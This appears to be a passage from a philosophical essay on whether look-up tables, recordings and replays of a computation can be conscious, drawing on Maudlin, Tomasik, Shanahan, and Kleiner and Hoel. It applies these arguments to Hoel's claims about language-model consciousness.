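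One reader replied that a tape holding only a final answer seems to contain too little to be conscious, but that a tape recording the computation's whole history might contain enough. Another objected that a full trace of a program isn't the program, but said that a machine replaying the trace would reproduce the consciousness. A third considered a machine with no inputs. Its starting state and the number N are enough to specify its state at step N, so the reader asked whether repeatedly adding 1 to a counter would amount to running the machine.

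The counter shows how little a replay might involve. But Maudlin's third claim doesn't imply that a tape in a drawer is conscious if a replay is, because the physical activity is different. That inference depends on Goetz's assumption that turning a process into a static record makes no difference if the information is the same. Tomasik rejects this, saying that a static mathematical representation of a computation isn't the same as performing it. Someone who agrees with Tomasik but thinks replays can be conscious still has to explain what playing the tape contributes, since no entry on it causes the next.

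Goetz also wondered whether the tape's problem was that it needed someone else to interpret it. A conscious device might be one that observes itself and so gives its own states their meaning. He didn't understand how any process could do this, but he thought a static tape clearly couldn't.

### Adding an observer to the recording

The observed table has the kind of part Goetz had in mind, an observer that computes its report at every tick from the outputs it receives. If someone deletes the table's 26 unread rows, the observer still compares each output with the one before and still reports 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. If experience depends entirely on the observer's states, as Rosenthal's theory implies, the deletion does not change it.

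But the observer also has an unused response. In this run it never receives two 0s in a row, so an observer that detected only repeated 1s would produce the same reports as one that detected any repeated output.

| Previous output | Present output | Report if it detects a repeat | Report if it detects two 1s | Occurrences in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
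| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |

If the first two inputs had been 0 and 1, the outputs at times 2 and 3 would both have been 0, and the two observers would have disagreed at time 3. So whether a report of 1 means "my output repeated" or "my last two outputs were 1" depends on how the observer would respond to two 0s, which it never receives in the example run. If the observer is itself a four-row table, that response is stored in another row that the device never reads. Adding a second observer to interpret the first wouldn't help, because the second would have unused responses too. Even if the observer received two 0s in earlier runs, it is hard to see how those runs could affect what the present run feels like.

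### Which claim to give up

If unread rows matter, Maudlin's third claim is false. In Maudlin's example, a future scanner records every neuron's firing in a person's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. Between the two periods, someone severed a connection that none of the active neurons used. Researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times, but if unused connections matter, the person might have been conscious only during the first. Someone who thinks unused connections matter can reply that severing one changes the brain's organisation very little and so might change the experience only slightly. But even a slight change would be strange if no neuron fired differently.

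One could also accept that recordings have experience. Tomasik comes close to this when he imagines dust particles that, by pure chance, briefly move in a way that mimics the firing of neurons in a conscious brain. Under slightly different conditions, the resemblance would have broken down. Tomasik doesn't think this settles the matter, and says he cares about Boltzmann brains, minds that form by a chance arrangement of matter. He treats counterfactuals as only one consideration when weighing interpretations of a system. But this gives little reason to think the extended table has experience. The dust reproduces the pattern of the whole process, while the five rows reproduce only its outputs and reports, so someone could consistently accept that the dust has experience and deny that the five rows do.

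Maudlin denies that running the right program is enough for experience. He thinks it may still be necessary, and that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious. But the physical activity itself has to support the counterfactuals, and in Olympia they depend on machinery that does nothing. This condition needs some limit, because a fault in an active circuit can change a counterfactual without changing the activity, and such a fault can't matter if present activity determines experience.

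The self-observing process does better than Olympia on this condition. At each tick, the value of y causes the next value of x, and the same connection would have passed on a different value if y had been different. A version of step 1 that requires parts to interact in this way can survive Maudlin's argument. The extended table has no such interaction between x and y, so it doesn't meet the condition even with all 31 rows.

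## Whether reports, introspection or experiments could tell the machines apart

Asking the machines whether they are in pain would not tell them apart until the tables ran out of rows. Suppose the self-observing process is a person with a headache, who tells her doctor that her head is throbbing. An observed table or an extended table built to match her would give the same answer. All three would also give the same reply if the doctor asked whether they were sure they really felt it.

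### Which one are you?

Tomasik imagines that doctors put you to sleep, make an atom-for-atom copy of you and lay it on the next bed. When you wake up, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. He concludes from cases like this that if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two minds deserve equal moral weight. He calls this the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability. Looking in a mirror or asking the doctors doesn't count as telling from the inside.

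The criterion covers brains with silicon neurons, and brains that keep their memories on a disk or on scraps of paper, if something could read the paper fast enough. Tomasik also applies it, with some reluctance, to a program that lists the position of every particle in your body and keeps updating the list. It might seem to cover look-up tables too, since a table that replaced you would output the statement that it couldn't tell itself apart from you.

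Tomasik replies that the criterion contains a hidden assumption about who "you" are. He illustrates this with a thought experiment of Nick Bostrom's, in which someone slides an insulator down the middle of the wires in an electronic brain, so that current can't cross between the two halves. You wouldn't notice anything, but it isn't clear whether there would still be one of you or now two. With a look-up table, there may be no "you" at all. Painting "I feel indistinguishable from you" on a rock would not make the rock you. Tomasik thinks that consciousness requires actually going through the algorithm, not just arriving at its result.

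This reply avoids an unwelcome result, but it makes the criterion useless for deciding about tables, because we would have to know that a table had a subject of experience before we could ask what that subject could tell from the inside. Tomasik concedes that one can get the conclusion one wants by choosing a definition of "you".

In 2016 he added that it is hard to say what counts as telling two minds apart. A Windows computer can correctly display the message that it isn't running a Mac operating system. A person with severe aphasia would fail a test that required making true statements, and a paralysed person would fail one that required pressing a button. He considered rewording the criterion to give equal weight to every clear instance of your brain, whatever its material, but that leaves open how much detail an instance needs.

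The toy machine suggests why introspection can't help here. In the self-observing process, the observer receives the values of x and y but no information about how the machine arrived at them. A larger observer could also inspect the circuits and report whether the machine calculates y or looks it up. But then the process and the observed table would give different reports, unless the table's builder made its observer report falsely. So matching reports don't reveal whether a machine calculates y or looks it up. Kanai and Ma make a similar point with a simulated scientist who can't tell whether her world is a simulation. They say it doesn't follow that her experience is the same as that of a scientist outside the simulation.

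Schwitzgebel has a more general reason for distrusting introspection. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues that introspection can't tell us which of them are. One is luminosity, the idea that having an experience always involves being aware of it or at least being in a position to know about it. If luminosity is essential, that counts against a bare table being conscious, because it has no observer. But you can't test the idea by looking for an experience of your own that you are in no way aware of, because finding it would make you aware of it, just as opening Drescher's fridge to check the light turns it on.

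### The simulated Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan imagines a person who learns that he is a simulation. Tiny robots enter the brain of Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, without his knowledge and gradually transfer the work of his neurons and their connections to an outside computer. This removes the physical feedback loops that his theory requires for consciousness, but his behaviour stays the same. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious.

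Someone then shows Twin Tononi a scan of his inactive brain. He can doubt the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or give up his view that a digital simulation of a brain would feel nothing. Shanahan thinks the twin would choose the last. The real Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he is certain of, and the twin has chains of cause and effect equivalent to those that produce this certainty.

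An extended table in Tononi's place would produce the same protest, but we would no longer have this reason to take it seriously. Tononi reaches his conclusion by thinking about the scan, and the simulation goes through corresponding steps, whereas the table goes straight from a record of inputs to a row. How seriously to take an observed table's protest depends on whether its observer does the thinking or only passes on an answer.

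Shanahan then makes the procedure reversible. While Tononi's brain is a simulation, someone tortures him, and afterwards his neurons take over again with all the changes they would have undergone. According to his theory he felt nothing, yet he remembers agony. He could call the memory an illusion, so Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory wiped before his neurons take over. Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept, however committed to the theory or short of money.

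He is probably right, but refusing the offer shows only that people aren't certain of the theory. Someone 95 per cent sure that the simulation would feel nothing could sensibly refuse. The memory of the first session is weak evidence too. A table that skipped the hour and put the right final state into Tononi's brain would leave him with the same memory, even though none of the states in between had occurred.

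Shanahan's other objection is about self-knowledge. He argues that a person can legitimately claim to know she is conscious only if her consciousness is among the causes of that claim. If consciousness depends on integrated information, this condition is hard to meet, since people don't measure the integrated information in their brains before saying that they are conscious. Shanahan imagines a machine that does measure its own integrated information. If someone replaced its parts with digital ones, it would correctly announce that it was no longer conscious.

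Some of the other theories meet this demand more easily. If experience consists in the interaction between x and y, then in the self-observing process the experience helps to cause the reports, because x and y determine m. In the extended table, x and y do not interact when the device gives a report. If Rosenthal is right, the observer's own state can cause a legitimate report in both the process and the observed table.

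### Comparing a theory with a twin

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so researchers infer it from what she says or does. They then compare this inference with what a theory predicts from other data, such as a brain scan. If the theory predicts that she sees a dog but she reports seeing a cat, either the theory or the inference is wrong. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue that this method creates a dilemma for theories of consciousness.

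Some theories base their predictions about experience on internal workings that can change while the reports stay the same. For example, a theory might say that the toy machine has experience only if x and y act on each other. It would then predict experience in the self-observing process and none in the extended table. Because the two give identical reports, an experimenter who relies on reports infers the same experience in both, which conflicts with the theory's prediction for at least one of them. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if every possible report has such a twin, a system that gives the same report but differs in predicted experience, then either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong. The unfolding argument against integrated information theory is an instance of this result. Their own examples of twins include neural networks and universal computers,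 and they set aside astronomically large tables of reports as a less reasonable case.

Other theories' predictions depend entirely on reports or behaviour. If a theory holds that a system experiences whatever it reports, its predictions can never conflict with an inference from reports, so it would pass every test, even one on a tape recorder. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory whose predictions follow strictly from the reports is either already false or impossible to refute with any conceivable data. This is a problem for the input-output version of the four-step argument, because no experiment of this kind could count against its step 1.

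*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that not every change that makes predictions independent of reports refutes a theory, so Kleiner and Hoel would have to show that a damaging change is available for each theory. One is clearly available for the theory about x and y, because replacing the process with an extended table would alter the theory's prediction, although replacing a circuit with relays wouldn't.

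A more serious gap in the proof is that it treats the inference as a fixed rule that leads from a report to an experience, regardless of what produced the report. A critic of tables can say that the rule works for people but not for tables. The theory about x and y could then be right about both machines, and only the inference about the table would be wrong.

Kleiner and Hoel consider a strong version of this reply, on which we trust only human reports. They object that we could then learn nothing about an octopus's experience from its behaviour. They add that the problem could return within human brains, because an experimenter might change a brain's internal activity without changing what the person reports. But a critic of tables doesn't have to reject all non-human evidence. We disregard a recorded voice complaining of a headache because of how a recording works, whatever we think about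 octopuses. However, the experimenter now needs some view about which mechanisms produce trustworthy reports, and that view differs between rival theories.

### Language models and learning

Hoel later used the dilemma to argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, aren't conscious. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that the system replying in your chat window could be a very wide neural network with one hidden layer, the shortest program that gives the same replies, or a look-up table.

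In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) calls a theory trivial if its predictions and the experimenter's inferences come from the same data. He argues that a look-up table has so little going on inside it that only a trivial theory could count it as conscious. One can replace the table with a one-layer network, and that network with a language model, without changing the outputs. If a theory counts the language model as conscious but not the table, it must rely on something that differs between these systems, and the twins, whose outputs match, then refute it. If it counts both as conscious, it is trivial. Hoel concludes that language models are not conscious.

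The last step assumes that trivial theories are false. Hoel acknowledges this, and explains that without the assumption his result is only that no informative theory could count a language model as conscious. He makes the assumption because otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness, which would be disappointing but could still be true.

The dilemma also threatens theories of human consciousness, and Hoel suggests learning as a way out. A static system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it can't substitute for a person who learns from every experience. Hoel considers a table that receives the whole history of inputs along with the latest one, but rejects it as a substitute because it needs a kind of input that the original doesn't.

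In the four-step argument, however, the tables themselves keep the record of inputs. A tester supplies only the latest input, as with the original process, and the same input can lead to different outputs. A table for a person could therefore pass any behavioural test of learning that the person passed, until it ran out of rows. Hoel could accept that adding to a record is a kind of learning, but he would then have to treat the table as a candidate for consciousness under his theory. Or he could require a special kind of learning, such as one he mentions in which experience changes the system without a separate memory that it reads and writes. This would exclude the table, but the table would still behave as the learner does, and that match in behaviour is what created the dilemma.

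Hoel also treats learning as only a necessary condition for consciousness. He says that attaching a small learning module to a language model wouldn't necessarily make the model conscious of its conversations. Similarly, an observed table's observer may change with every report, but it doesn't follow that the system is conscious of what the table is doing.

By November 2026 Hoel had moved to a less ambitious claim. In the paper on designing AI systems to be poor candidates for consciousness, Hoel acknowledges that developers could escape the earlier proof by adding a minimal form of learning, and instead considers how many theories could apply to a given system. Theories based on internal structure or activity have almost nothing to apply to in a table. A theory that counted the stored entries themselves as conscious would also have to count books as conscious. Only behaviourist theories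 are left, so tables have what Hoel calls minimal potential for consciousness.

Hoel argues that behaviourist theories also face problems. Dreamers, babies and people with locked-in syndrome have experiences while showing little intelligent behaviour. Stimulating someone's brain with a magnetic field can make her see colours, but controlling her speech to make her say "red" would not. If reading out a stored reply were enough for experience, sending a chat to two monitors might double the number of subjects.

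An input-output functionalist can answer some of this, because a dreamer who would describe her dream if woken differs from a dreamless sleeper in what she would do. The point about speech is harder to answer without counting some events inside the brain as outputs. Minimal potential is not the same as low probability, because if one of the few theories that apply to tables is true, it doesn't matter how many others don't apply. Hoel leaves open how to convert one into the other.

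### A table too large to question

In June 2026 julianrdcosta objected, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, that Hoel's 2025 argument depends on a device nobody could ever test. Only a physical table has behaviour, and nobody could build one for even a small language model. Pythia-12b, for example, handles up to 2,048 words or word fragments at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,688. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its output for every possible input would take up about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, far more than data centres covering every planet in the galaxy could hold. julianrdcosta argues that if you actually observe such a system's replies, something with a good deal of internal structure must be producing them.

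That is a sound inference about any chatbot we meet, and it resembles Aaronson's and Dennett's points about size. But it doesn't justify the essay's title, because a device can have plenty of internal structure and no experience, as a weather simulation presumably does.

In a comment on the essay, Hoel replies that a theory shouldn't escape refutation just because the machine that would refute it is too big to build. He says physicists would start looking for alternatives to general relativity if someone could define a machine that would falsify it. He adds that the table is only one end of his chain, and one could use the one-layer network or the shortest program instead.

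Hoel is right that size alone doesn't settle the matter. A small table can stand in for a small process, and the 31-row table would be easy to build. But he overlooks a difference when he compares the case with general relativity. To refute a theory of gravity, we would need to know how the imagined machine would move. We know what reports the table would give, because we have stipulated them, but we don't know whether they would be true, and having the resources to build a larger table wouldn't tell us.

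### Where the observed table falls

An observed table contains a working mechanism, its observer, so it doesn't fit Hoel's description of a table with almost nothing inside it. A theory that requires self-monitoring can apply to this observer. On Hoel's measure, the observed table should therefore have more potential for consciousness than a bare table, and replacing the observer with stored reports should remove the added potential.

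If the toy machine stands for a conscious process, three simple theories imply different conclusions about the three machines, although the reports are always 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

| What experience requires | Self-observing process | Observed table | Extended table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between x and y | Yes | No | No |
| A running observer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right outputs and reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

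An experimenter who trusts all the reports equally will reject the theory about interaction and the theory about observers. The remaining theory fits the reports, but it would have fit any other reports too. An experimenter who trusts only the process's reports will find that all three theories fit. So an experimenter can't decide between the theories by asking the machines more questions.

Tampering with the machines does show how they differ, since only a running observer corrects its reports when someone damages a row. This is a reason to treat the observer's reports as evidence about the outputs and the stored reports as evidence only of what someone once wrote down. But reports can respond to the facts without any experience being involved, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke.

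Researchers could instead test theories on people, whose reports nearly everyone trusts, and then apply the most successful theory to the tables. They might disrupt a person's self-monitoring while leaving her perception intact, or the reverse, and see which theory explained her reports more simply. Kleiner and Hoel wouldn't accept this as a complete answer, because they think the behaviour of other creatures should be able to overturn a theory based on humans. It is still the most promising approach, since the alternative is to trust reports from devices whose makers chose every word. Its weakness is that disrupting part of a brain leaves the rest working, so even a theory that did well in these tests would have to be extended far beyond the cases tested to cover an observer attached to a look-up table.

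### Choosing what to care about

Tomasik thinks no experiment could settle the question, because once we know how the particles in a brain or a table move, there is nothing further to discover. We then have to choose which movements to call suffering. He compares happiness to freedom and justice, which are complicated, fuzzy categories rather than quantities like mass.

Some interpretations are still better than others. Suppose that a character in a video game runs away when someone shoots at it. Saying that it loves bullets and is spacing them out to savour each one is much more strained than saying that it doesn't like getting shot, because nothing in its code produces thoughts about savouring bullets.

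jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, defends a related view by comparing experience with temperature. Physicists discovered that the average kinetic energy of a gas's particles does everything we expect of temperature, such as making mercury expand. Nobody then asks whether the gas is *really* hot. Perhaps experience, too, is just whatever causes us to report it and does the rest of its usual work. jacktlab argues that Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma arises only for people who think that experience is something more than its causal role and also has no effects of its own. Hoel replied in a comment that the ways out this leaves, illusionism and a dualism on which the mind acts on matter, are extreme positions. He added that if consciousness is an illusion, language models don't have it either.

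Even if the comparison with temperature is correct, we still have to specify which causal role the word "experience" refers to. The verdict on the extended table depends on whether that role includes the effects of one internal state on another. For temperature, we had thermometers and a settled list of effects before anyone looked for the underlying property. We have no settled list of effects for experience, and disagreements about look-up tables are partly disagreements about what belongs on that list.

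Realists think that there is more to find out. Schwitzgebel takes the dispute about AI consciousness to be substantive, not merely a dispute about how to apply a word to agreed facts. The woman with the headache is the realist's best example. She doesn't decide to classify her state as painful, and her head would still throb if her doctor decided not to care about it. A realist would say that if an extended table replaced her, whether anything still hurt wouldn't depend on anyone's decision either. Tomasik can reply that her certainty concerns her own case, and that extending the word "pain" to a very different system still involves a choice. That seems right about the word, but it is harder to believe that the question of whether the replacement is in pain is only about our choice of words.

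The two views lead to different ways of thinking about moral status. Tomasik proposes a second criterion that a mind matters if it can reflect, with or without words, on what its emotions feel like, and that those emotions make its life go well or badly. An observed table might still have the part that reflects, but with stored answers in place of the emotions. By this standard it would have lost the main thing that matters, even though its observer still worked. Tomasik could give it a little moral weight for whatever resemblance remained, and someone who cared more about self-awareness could give it more without making a factual error.

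For a realist, such a person could be badly mistaken without ever finding out. With AI, Schwitzgebel says, we could make either of two mistakes, denying rights to beings that feel as much as we do or sacrificing real human interests for things that feel nothing. Nobody will face this decision about an extended table for a whole human life, because nobody can build one. But stored answers could replace a small part of a brain, and a patient considering the operation would have to weigh the risk for herself. Her surgeons could promise that she would wake up and report no change, but they would have designed the implant to produce that report.
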